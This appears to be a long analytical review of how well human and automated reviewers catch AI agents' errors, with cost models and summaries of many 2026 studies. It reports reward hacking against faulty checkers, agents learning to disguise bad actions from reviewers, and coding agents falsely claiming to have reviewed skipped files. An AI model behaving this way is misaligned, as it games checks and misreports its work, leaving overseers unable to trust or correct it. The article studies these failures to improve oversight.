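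Disagreement between raters can be a sign that their judgments may be wrong. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) gave less weight to rewards on which simulated raters disagreed, and agents in grid worlds and simulated robots exploited faulty rewards less often. Like the Dawid-Skene method, this approach misses mistakes that all the raters share.

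### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

A model can learn to trigger a rater's systematic errors, but not random ones. Suppose a rater approves 95% of answers that sound confident, whether right or wrong. Among other answers, the rater approves 90% of correct ones and 20% of wrong ones. If only 2% of the model's answers sound confident at first, a test of the rater gives a J of 0.69, which looks safe. But confident answers are approved more often, so training makes them more common. Once every answer sounds confident, the rater approves correct and wrong answers at the same 95% rate, so J is zero and training no longer favors correct answers.

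In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced this effect on purpose. They trained two models on sums with decimals and built a different fault into the checker in each run. Moderate random errors delayed learning but barely changed the final accuracy. When the checker passed any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word and stopped improving at 64.3%, according to Gupta and Joshi. When the trigger word was "python", the model began to write imitation code with made-up results, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker.

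The difference arose because answers that began with "Certainly" still contained mostly sound arithmetic, whereas answers with the other word had imitation code in its place. The checker's initial error rate did not predict how much it harmed training. A checker that accepted both slightly high and slightly low answers made training level off. One that accepted errors in only one direction made fewer mistakes at the start but led to a worse result, because it steadily pushed the model in that direction.

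Wrongly failing good answers did less harm in these tests, even on a large scale. When the checker failed every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. The other model added repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

Language models used as judges have such weaknesses even when nobody plants them. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which 94% of the outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", because the judge tended to approve answers that opened that way. Human raters can have similar weaknesses. If they tend to approve answers that are long, confident or flattering, the model earns approval for those traits whether or not the content is right. The planted errors in arithmetic show how this can happen, but not how quickly a model would find human raters' habits.

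A systematic error does this kind of damage only if the model can find and repeat it. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi study Python problems whose tests accept some wrong programs. They report that these tests inflated the training score without changing accuracy on new problems, and that the model did not learn to produce more of those wrong programs over 800 training steps.

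Occasionally using a reliable checker can help. Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect checker on every tenth training step kept accuracy rising in runs where it would otherwise have levelled off. They had to use it on every second step to prevent a collapse. In most cases, the model still kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct answers.

### When review decisions become training data

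A company whose staff approve or reject an agent's actions builds up a large set of judgments, and it may seem wasteful not to train on them. The reviewer then takes the place of the checker. A reviewer with catch rate d and false-block rate f approves a share 1 − f of good actions and 1 − d of bad ones, so

J = (1 − f) − (1 − d) = d − f

The reviewer described at the start, with d = 70% and f = 10%, has a J of 0.6, so random errors at these rates would still leave a useful signal. Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If a reviewer with that rate also stopped more than 13.6% of safe commands, J would be negative and training on their decisions would make the agent worse.

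Individual labels can be unreliable even when J is high. In the earlier example, the reviewer stopped 26 actions, and 19 of them were good. A developer who used all 26 as examples of bad behaviour would be wrong about 73% of them. The developer should also leave out the 800 unreviewed actions, because counting them as approved would reduce J from 0.6 to r × (d − f) = 0.12.

Approved actions look safer to imitate, since only 3 of the 174 (1.7%) were bad, but even a small share of bad examples may do harm. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which 1.2% of the example solutions contained cheating, and two of the six models trained on them began to cheat within 100 steps of later reinforcement learning. People sometimes discover a mistaken approval when the action causes damage. A rejected action never runs, so nobody learns that the rejection was a mistake unless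 someone checks it again.

Training on these decisions also changes what reviewers see. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 50 of them bad, and reviewers check them all. Of the bad actions, 40 are obviously bad, and reviewers catch 85% of them. The other 10 look harmless, and reviewers catch 10% of them. Overall, reviewers catch 70% of the bad actions, and 15 run. The table shows two possible effects of training on the reviewers' decisions, assuming reviewers wrongly stop 10% of good actions in every case.

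| | Before training | Agent drops the obvious bad actions | Agent makes all bad actions look harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad actions proposed | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Catch rate | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| Bad actions that run | 15 | 9 | 45 |
| All actions stopped | 130 | 100 | 100 |

In the second case the agent has become safer, and in the third three times as much harm gets through as before. Reviewers stop 100 actions either way, so the company cannot tell the two cases apart by counting rejections. The company could also misjudge both if it relied on the old 70% catch rate.

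Developers who train on review decisions should have a more careful reviewer recheck a random sample of approved and rejected actions, and keep that sample out of the training data. They should repeat the check after each round of training, because an agent trained on its reviewers' approvals is likely to make the mistakes those reviewers miss.

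## Working out how much review is worth its cost

Review costs money even when the reviewer finds nothing wrong, because someone has to read each action. Reviewers will also block some good actions. A designer can weigh these drawbacks against the harm that review prevents, using the agent's error rate (p), the reviewer's catch rate (d) and the reviewer's false-block rate (f).

### When a veto pays for itself

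Suppose a reviewer can stop an action but cannot change it. A bad action does H dollars of harm, wrongly blocking a good action costs B dollars, and each review costs c dollars. An average review prevents p × d × H of harm and blocks a good action with probability (1 − p) × f. Review therefore pays when

p × d × H > c + (1 − p) × f × B

Solving for p gives the error rate above which review is worth having:

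p > (c + fB) / (dH + fB)

Suppose a bad action does $2,000 of harm (H), wrongly blocking a good action loses $50 (B), each review costs $3 (c), and the reviewer wrongly blocks 2% of good actions (f). If the reviewer catches 80% of bad actions, review pays for itself once more than about 0.25% of the agent's actions are bad. If the reviewer catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, that threshold rises to about 1.5%. When 1% of actions are bad, a review costs about $4 on average, including losses from wrongly blocked actions, and prevents an average of $16 of harm at the higher catch rate or $2.72 at the lower one. The testers' catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which would raise the threshold from about 1.2% to 4%.

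The rule compares review with letting the agent run unchecked, but a company can also switch the agent off. If $50 is the full value of a good action, an average reviewed action is worth

(1 − p)(1 − f)B − p(1 − d)H − c

and the agent is worth running with review only while this is positive.

| Catch rate | Review is better than no review above | Agent loses money despite review above |
|---|---|---|
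| 80% | 0.25% errors | 10.2% errors |
| 13.6% | 1.5% errors | 2.6% errors |

A reviewer who misses most bad actions is therefore worth paying only when the agent's error rate is between 1.5% and 2.6%. Below that range, the agent does better without the reviewer. Above it, the company should find a better reviewer or stop using the agent.

The result depends heavily on H, the cost of a bad action. If H is $20 instead of $2,000, even the reviewer with the 80% catch rate is worth the cost only when the error rate is above 24%, so a designer should apply the rule separately to actions with different stakes.

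The review cost, c, should also include the cost of delay. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this as the extra time other tasks wait when a reviewer spends slightly longer on one of them. In a simple queue with random arrivals and review times, the average wait is the length of one review if the reviewer is busy half the time, and nine reviews if the reviewer is busy 90% of the time. If the delay from each review costs $5, c rises from $3 to $8, and the break-even error rate at an 80% catch rate rises from 0.25% to 0.56%.

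When the rates and costs are constant, every randomly chosen review has the same expected benefit. The cheapest policy is then to review everything or nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) derives the same result for agent approvals, but shows that partial review can be best if unreviewed errors lead to further errors. In its model, the cost per action is

c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

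where a is the share of actions that run without review, h is the expected harm from one of them, and β measures how strongly errors build on each other. With β = 1.5 and h equal to 30% of the review cost, the best policy leaves 78% of actions unreviewed. If h is 80% of the review cost, it leaves only 8% unreviewed. A designer would have to estimate β, and it matters a great deal, because at β = 0.5 the 8% becomes 25%. The model also assumes that reviewed actions do no harm, so it overstates the value of a reviewer who misses things.

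### The review rate needed to meet a target

An organisation may have to keep errors below a fixed limit, whatever the cheapest policy is. Under random review, as in the earlier count of 1,000 actions, a share p(1 − r × d) of proposed actions is bad and still runs. To bring this down to a target t, the review rate has to be

r = (1 − t/p) / d

Cutting errors from 2% to 0.5% means stopping three quarters of the bad actions. If reviewers catch 90% of the bad actions they check, they need to check 83% of all actions. If they catch only 70%, they can't meet the target, because checking every action would still leave an error rate of 0.6%. Improving the agent may then be easier. If its error rate before review fell to 1%, the same reviewers could meet the target by checking 71% of its actions.

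When software picks out the cases for review, the share of errors corrected is the share it flags multiplied by the share of flagged errors that reviewers correct. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for a US food-assistance programme. In its main scenario, the AI flagged 80% of the errors it was able to detect and reviewers corrected 80% of those, so 64% of detectable errors were fixed. When people reviewed only flagged cases, raising their success rate from 60% to 100% increased the number of jurisdictions that could meet the payment-error target from 17 to 21, but it could not fix errors in cases they never saw. When they also carried out ordinary reviews of other cases, 24 jurisdictions could meet the target even at the 60% success rate.

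Targeted review can take much less work than random review, though such comparisons need care. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked 275 entries in a data set that translates English text into formal logic and found that 42.5% of the translations were wrong. A perfect reviewer who picked entries at random would have to check 76% of them (1 − 10/42.5) to reach 90% accuracy. In a simulation where a language model chose which entries the reviewer saw first, checking 20% was enough.

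Better targeting cannot explain all of this saving. Reviewing 20% of the entries can remove at most 20 percentage points of errors, which would leave 22.5% wrong. The language model also replaced translations it judged incorrect, and these replacements must have removed at least another 12.5 points. But the same procedure lowered accuracy by up to 5 points on a data set whose translations were already correct.

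### When reviewing more catches less

The formulas above assume that the catch rate stays the same however much people review. Suppose instead that it falls with the workload, according to the invented curve

d = 0.9 − 0.6r

The share of all bad actions that the reviewer stops is then r × d = 0.9r − 0.6r², which peaks at r = 75%. The table adds the costs from the veto example, with an error rate of 0.5%.

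| Review rate | Catch rate | Share of bad actions stopped | Net benefit per 1,000 proposed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 19% | $876 |
| 42% | 65% | 27% | $1,044 |
| 50% | 60% | 30% | $1,003 |
| 75% | 45% | 34% | $379 |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | −$995 |

Reviewing every action stops no more bad actions than reviewing half of all actions, and fewer than reviewing three quarters. The most profitable review rate is lower, about 42%, because each additional review costs the same but adds less benefit. At a 75% rate, the average review still covers its cost, but the last reviews added prevent almost nothing. Designers should therefore ask how many more bad actions reviewers would stop if they checked another hundred actions.

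A heavier workload does not always have this effect. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. With κ = 5 minutes, a reviewer who has 200 minutes for 100 drafts would catch 33% of the errors by spending 2 minutes on each draft. Spending 10 minutes on each of 20 random drafts would catch only 17%, because the first minutes of a check find the most. In this model, rushing lowers the catch rate per draft, but spreading the time more widely still raises the total. The total falls only if something else goes wrong, such as tiredness, boredom or a habit of approving everything.

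Lijo also works out how long a check should take. Suppose an error takes R minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it and D minutes to deal with later if they do not. Checking pays only if the error rate is above

κ / (D − R)

With κ = 5, R = 10 and D = 600, the break-even error rate is 0.85%. Above that rate, the best checking time is κ × ln(error rate / break-even rate), which is about 9 minutes per draft at an error rate of 5% and 12 minutes at 10%. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. A more accurate AI therefore saves time for a reviewer who follows this rule, but it does not improve the finished work until the AI's error rate falls below 0.85%.

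Reviewers work faster but miss more errors when they overrate the AI. If the error rate is 10% but the reviewer believes it is 1%, they spend less than a minute on each draft, and 8.5% of drafts go out with errors. They appear to save about 12 minutes per draft, but they lose 33.5 minutes once later repairs are counted.

Lijo tested the prediction on an AI reviewer that could check nine figures in each short business brief. When its instructions understated the error rate tenfold, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The experiment did not test people, but it suggests telling reviewers how often the AI is actually wrong.

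### When the reviewer replaces the AI's answer

In many jobs the reviewer gives their own answer, for instance a diagnosis, and that answer becomes final. A reviewer with only a veto cannot introduce a new bad action, but one who replaces answers can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The change in overall accuracy is

share of cases sent × (person's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

Suppose an AI system handles 1,000 cases. It is right on 95% of the 800 easy ones and 60% of the 200 hard ones, or 88% overall. A person is right on 85% of the easy cases and 75% of the hard ones, or 83% overall. Letting the person decide every case would lower accuracy by 5 points, but sending them only the hard cases would raise it by 3 points, to 91%. The person's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much their review would help, and a designer has to measure their accuracy on the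 cases they will receive.

In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) checked this rule on a program that predicts whether water in the Columbia River is warm enough to harm salmon. The program was 93.05% accurate on the days it sent to a simulated reviewer. As the rule predicts, review began to raise accuracy when the reviewer's accuracy was somewhere between 90% and 95%.

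When some errors cost more than others, a less accurate person can still be worth asking. In the river example, missing a dangerous day costs 100 units, a false alarm costs 3 and a review costs 1. Suppose the program predicts a safe day but puts the chance of danger at 5%. Accepting the prediction costs 5 units on average. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time, whatever the conditions, costs

1 + 0.1 × (0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 3) ≈ 1.8 units

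The program is right more often than this reviewer, at 95%, but all of its mistakes here are the expensive kind.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

A designer can pick out hard cases by setting a confidence threshold and sending a person every case where the AI system's confidence falls below it. This works only if the system's confidence is a reasonable guide to how often it is right.

Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, study yes/no decisions with two thresholds. A program gives each case a score s, the probability that the answer is yes. It answers "no" below the lower threshold and "yes" above the upper one, and people decide the cases in between. If the scores are accurate and the reviewers are perfect, reviewing a case prevents an average of

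min(s, 1 − s)

errors. That is half an error at a score of 50%, a tenth at 90% and a hundredth at 99%, so each additional review is worth less than the one before.

Their simulation used 10,000 cases with scores concentrated near 0 and 1, and measured results by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false positives and missed positives. Without review, these scores imply an F1 of about 0.88. Reviewing the most uncertain 20% of cases raised it by about 0.05, to about 0.93, and reviewing the remaining 80% adds another 0.07.

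Muric and Minton calculated an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of cases reviewed, using real scores from their own record-matching program. They had no correct answers for those records and calculated the figure by assuming that the scores were accurate.

When reviewers make mistakes, more review eventually stops helping. A person who is right 90% of the time adds errors, on average, by deciding cases that the program is more than 90% likely to get right. With the simulated scores, accuracy would be about 91% if this person reviewed the most uncertain 20% of cases and 90% if they reviewed all of them.

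*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) combines the reviewer's mistakes with the costs. Suppose a program reads amounts from invoices, an error costs L dollars, a review costs c dollars, and a share e of amounts is still wrong after review. A person should then check an amount if the program's probability of being right is below

1 − e − c/L

With e = 5% and c = $3, the threshold is 65% when an error costs $10, 92% when it costs $100 and just under 95% when it costs $2,000. Once errors are expensive, the threshold depends almost entirely on the reviewer's own error rate, and increasing the cost of an error further hardly changes which cases to send for review.

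More complex estimates of risk do not always lead to better decisions. Yu and colleagues trained a model on six kinds of signal to predict the river program's errors. It ranked them slightly better than the program's own confidence did, but it cost 0.567 units per day with 44% of days reviewed, while a simple confidence rule cost 0.416 with 31% reviewed. A missed danger costs 100 times as much as a review, so with a perfect reviewer, any "safe" prediction with more than a 1% risk of error is worth checking. The trained model had to estimate risks that small from only 1,195 examples.

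### Learning when to hand over a case

A confidence threshold doesn't depend on what the person is good at. In *learning to defer*, a program learns from examples which cases to hand over. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) gives the ideal rule when all errors are equally bad, which is to hand over a case if the person is more likely to be right than the model. This matches the earlier rule for when an agent should follow an advisor's answer.

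A person's accuracy can change during a shift. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) built a program that also takes into account how many cases the person has already handled. They trained it with simulated people whose accuracy rises briefly at the start of a session and then declines. In a test with 200 photographs per session, the simulated people's accuracy peaked at 80% to 100% and fell towards 40% to 50%, while the image classifier was right about 65% of the time. Handing a difficult photograph to the person therefore helped early in the session but could do harm later.

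The program was more accurate than methods that assume people's accuracy stays constant, whatever share of the cases people handled. But the simulated people never recovered during a session, so the test does not show how much a break would help.

Handing a case over also means choosing between the person's judgment and the model's, but combining what they know can work better. It did with the physician whose choices revealed facts that the agent could not see. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which even the best rule for handing cases over is right only half the time, while a model that receives the person's extra information is always right.

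### Two agents with the same accuracy

An agent's ability to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones can matter more than a small difference in accuracy. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI study, tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, the agent searched a patient's record, answered a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated its confidence.

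The researchers used half of the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each agent and the other half to test it. Answers below the threshold went to review. The accuracy of the whole system is

share accepted × agent's accuracy on those + share reviewed × reviewer's accuracy

An agent passed if the researchers could be 95% confident that this figure was at least 76%. They assumed that reviewers would resolve 90% of the cases correctly.

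| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Agent's accuracy on the other cases | 78.1% | 83.7% |
| Estimated accuracy with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |

GPT-5.4 needed a third more review than Sonnet 5, even though it was slightly more accurate on its own. Its confidence predicted its mistakes less well, so more of them went unchecked.

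The required review rate also depends on how finely an agent grades its confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and only reviewing every case met the researchers' requirements. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate without review. Qwen's confidence values were more informative, but it needed review in 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax. Qwen's nearest available threshold overshot the target by 11 points. Comparing agents at a single target can therefore mislead, so Chatrath and colleagues recommend using a range of targets.

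A threshold that just meets the target in testing may not meet it in use. GLM 5.2 reached an estimated 76.2% with only 10.9% review, but it failed because the lower end of its confidence range was 72.5%. The researchers had tried to prevent such failures by aiming 5 points above each target when they chose thresholds. Across all targets, 95% of the policies passed with this margin, compared with 46% without it.

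The comparison depends heavily on the assumed accuracy of reviewers. The table shows how much review each agent needed when Chatrath and colleagues changed that assumption and chose new thresholds.

| Assumed reviewer accuracy | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 85% | 49.9% | 29.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 95% | 29.3% | 25.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

With perfect reviewers, the two agents need almost the same amount of review, but with reviewers who are right 80% of the time, GPT-5.4 needs 27 points more than the other agent. Reviewer accuracy also limits the accuracy of the whole system. When reviewers were assumed to be right 90% of the time, no threshold could raise the system's accuracy above 90%, because the agents' accuracy on accepted cases was always below that.

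The 90% assumption may be generous, because reviewers receive the cases the agent was least sure about, and those may be hard for people too. At the original thresholds, Sonnet 5 would still pass if reviewers were right on 68% of the cases they received, while GPT-5.4 would need 80.5%. A hospital whose clinicians resolved 75% of such cases correctly could therefore use the Sonnet 5 policy but not the GPT-5.4 one. A buyer can ask for this break-even figure and test their own reviewers against it.

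### Checking a sample to discover a fault

The break-even rule counts only the harm that a reviewer prevents immediately. Review also shows how often the agent is wrong, and nobody can apply the rule without knowing that. A company may therefore want to check a small random sample of the agent's actions even when the agent seems too reliable for routine review to be worthwhile.

If a share p of actions is bad and the reviewer recognises a share d of those, the chance that n random checks reveal none of them is (1 − p × d)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the company needs about

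n = 3 / (p × d)

checks, where 3 is approximately the natural logarithm of 20. An error that affects one action in a thousand takes about 3,000 checks by a perfect reviewer. It takes 6,000 if reviewers miss half of the errors they see, and about 22,000 at a catch rate of 13.6%.

Errors can do a lot of damage before reviewers find them. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and one in 1,000 is bad. If people check 1% of the actions, 3,000 checks take 30 days, during which the agent takes about 300 bad actions. Checking 10% shortens this to three days and about 30 bad actions. If the fault affects only one kind of task, the company needs 3,000 checks of that kind of task, and a sample spread over all of the agent's work may include very few.

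The same formula shows that a clean record may prove little. After 1,000 checks without an error, a company with perfect reviewers can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.3%. If its reviewers catch only 13.6% of errors, the rate could still be as high as 2.2%. In the veto example, even those reviewers would be worth their cost at an error rate of 1.5%. In Lijo's example, checking stops being worthwhile below an error rate of 0.85%, and a company would need 352 thoroughly checked drafts in a row without an error before it could stop. An audit sample therefore needs more careful reviewers than routine approval does, and the company has to know their catch rate to interpret the result.

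## How well people review AI actions in practice

In studies of people overseeing AI agents, reviewers' catch rates range from about 14% to about 60%. The lowest figure comes from the largest study, in which people had to notice one dangerous command among many routine prompts.

### The Claude Code permission study

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured.

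The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. With so many testers, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported the number of commands that only one of them, the tester or the check, stopped, so the rest of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | All |
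|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automatic check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| All | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the check alone. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the check allowed. They refused 6, so the commands that got past the check were probably harder for people to recognise too.

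The automatic check's catch rate stayed flat over a session, while the testers' fell from about 17% to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit could explain the decline, but part of it may be because testers who quickly approve everything are more likely to reach 50 prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little at stake, so a developer protecting a live database might read more carefully. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study cannot show whether people become more alert after catching one. It also doesn't report how often testers blocked safe commands.

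Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and it published the results a week before the automatic check became the default. Outside companies tested the check but not the human reviewers. In one test, Apollo Research used synthetic attacks, and the check's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

An earlier Anthropic test used 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The check missed 17% of them, and with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic wrote then that switching to the check was "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. The 13.6% figure is therefore a better description of how people typically click through prompts than of the best they can do.

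### What users approve and what they stop reviewing

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That rate alone does not prove that they review badly, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 1% were dangerous.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they clearly do not approve everything out of habit. But a plan describes a whole piece of work, which users may reject simply because they prefer another approach, while a permission prompt shows one technical step, often in the middle of a task. Neither the figure for plans nor the one for permission prompts measures how often users catch bad actions, because nobody knows how many of the plans or commands were bad.

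*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that frequent approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than trust in the agent. A company that treats past approvals as a sign of what users want could therefore grant an agent permissions that nobody carefully considered.

Many users avoid permission prompts. In June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval. Nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. People review almost no actions in these sessions, so their skill as reviewers hardly matters.

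*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without approval prompts, and in 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do (some reports involved both). For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code the script contains.

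Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work, and because a language model graded the harm.

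### Reviewing a finished piece of work

People often review an agent's finished work instead of its individual commands, which gives them more time to think but also means they have to decide what to check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it contained a silent defect that passed those checks. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

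Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

They had not simply skipped the review. The table shows how far they got on the 71 tasks.

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
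| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants fixed the defect without a targeted test, one by reading and editing the code. The largest drop was from doing any check to doing one that could reveal the defect. In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not realise what it meant.

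Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, but they spent some of the extra time making the repair. Neither eye movements nor heart rate reliably distinguished good review from poor.

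Better displays can make review faster without making it more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that browses the web. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it guessed, and only half of the participants noticed.

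The second study compared three ways to summarise the agent's work. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited summary and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Several people accepted wrong answers because the steps looked reasonable. The tasks also differed between formats, so the formats may not explain all of the difference in accuracy.

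The third study compared the standard interface with a new one that included the list of requirements. With the new interface, participants found errors about 40 seconds faster, and their overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%. Judging from the published averages, however, they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface. The improvement in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people had wrongly rejected with the standard interface. When participants missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface, compared with 3.6 with the standard one. The researchers suggest that the green check marks beside requirements may have contributed to this false confidence.

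### How experienced developers divide their attention

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, most of whom used agents every day. They found four kinds of oversight work: setting limits before a task, planning with the agent, watching it run and reviewing the result. Developers rarely watched the agent in real time. Many divided a large task into small ones to make each result easier to review.

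They also took shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it did, accepted code because it passed the tests, skimmed the output for signs of trouble, and trusted the agent when they did not know the subject. These habits save time, but they work only if the plan is accurate and the tests cover the important cases. The silent defects in the Python study passed the supplied checks, so a developer who relied on those checks would have missed them.

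Relying on the agent's own report is risky too. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite a study in which coding agents skipped some of the files they were supposed to review. This happened in 68% of runs, and in 80% of those, the agents claimed to have reviewed everything or did not mention the skipped files. Wang and colleagues also used a language model to examine 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original mistake typically occurred about a fifth of the way through, and in 72% of the runs the record contained evidence against it before the failure. A careful reader could therefore often find the error, but only by reading far more than the final answer.

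Approving each step separately can also fail because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, several permitted actions can combine to cause harm. For example, reading a confidential file and sending an email may each be acceptable, but together they leak the file if the agent puts its contents in the email. A reviewer who sees one action at a time could approve every step correctly and still allow the leak.

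Dhanorkar and colleagues' sample came mostly from one large technology company, and their interviews cannot measure how many errors each habit lets through. But the interviews show that developers review more carefully when the stakes are higher. One developer read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

### Older explanations from psychology

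Psychologists studied these problems long before AI agents existed. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) argued that automation leaves people with the hardest part of the job, stepping in when something unusual happens, while taking away the practice that would prepare them for it. Her paper analyzed industrial systems and did not report an experiment or an effect size.

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) measured how well people detect automation failures. People in a flight simulation monitored an automated engine system while doing two other tasks by hand. They detected about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when it varied. People who had only the engine system to monitor detected failures well. A developer who approves commands in the middle of other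 work resembles the multitasking group with constant reliability, since the agent seems consistently reliable and the main task competes for attention.

Rare errors are also easy to miss. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. They gave up sooner when tools were rare because most pictures had no tool to find.

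This matters for reliable agents because their bad actions are rare. But the effect is too small to explain the Claude Code result by itself. People searching for rare tools still found 70% of them, about five times the testers' catch rate. The searchers knew exactly what they were looking for and had no other task.

### When people and AI do better together

A reviewer can be useful without catching every error, but ideally a person and an AI system together should outperform either one alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments, found that the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The difference was −0.23 in Hedges' g, which divides a difference between averages by the standard deviation and corrects for small samples. An effect of 0.2 is usually considered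 small.

In the meta-analysis, human-AI teams outperformed people working alone by an effect size of 0.64. They did worse only when compared with the better of the human or the AI alone, though Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues summarise the meta-analysis as finding that teams do worse than either alone.

When people were more accurate than the AI system, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, but it did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was more accurate. Combinations lost 0.27 on decisions, such as classifying an image, and gained 0.19 on creative tasks, though that gain was not statistically significant.

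These averages do not translate directly into catch rates. In many of the experiments, people saw the AI system's answer and then gave their own, whereas people who review an agent's actions can often only veto them. Still, the pattern suggests that people add the most when they know something the AI system does not. As agents become more accurate, a general instruction to "check the output" is less likely to improve the result.

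### Does overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce more steps than people can follow, so reviewers become passive and approve actions quickly. Reviewers also get less practice at the skills they need to judge the work, because the agent does it for them. If developers treat quick approvals as a sign of success and train on them, agents may learn to produce confident summaries that discourage scrutiny.

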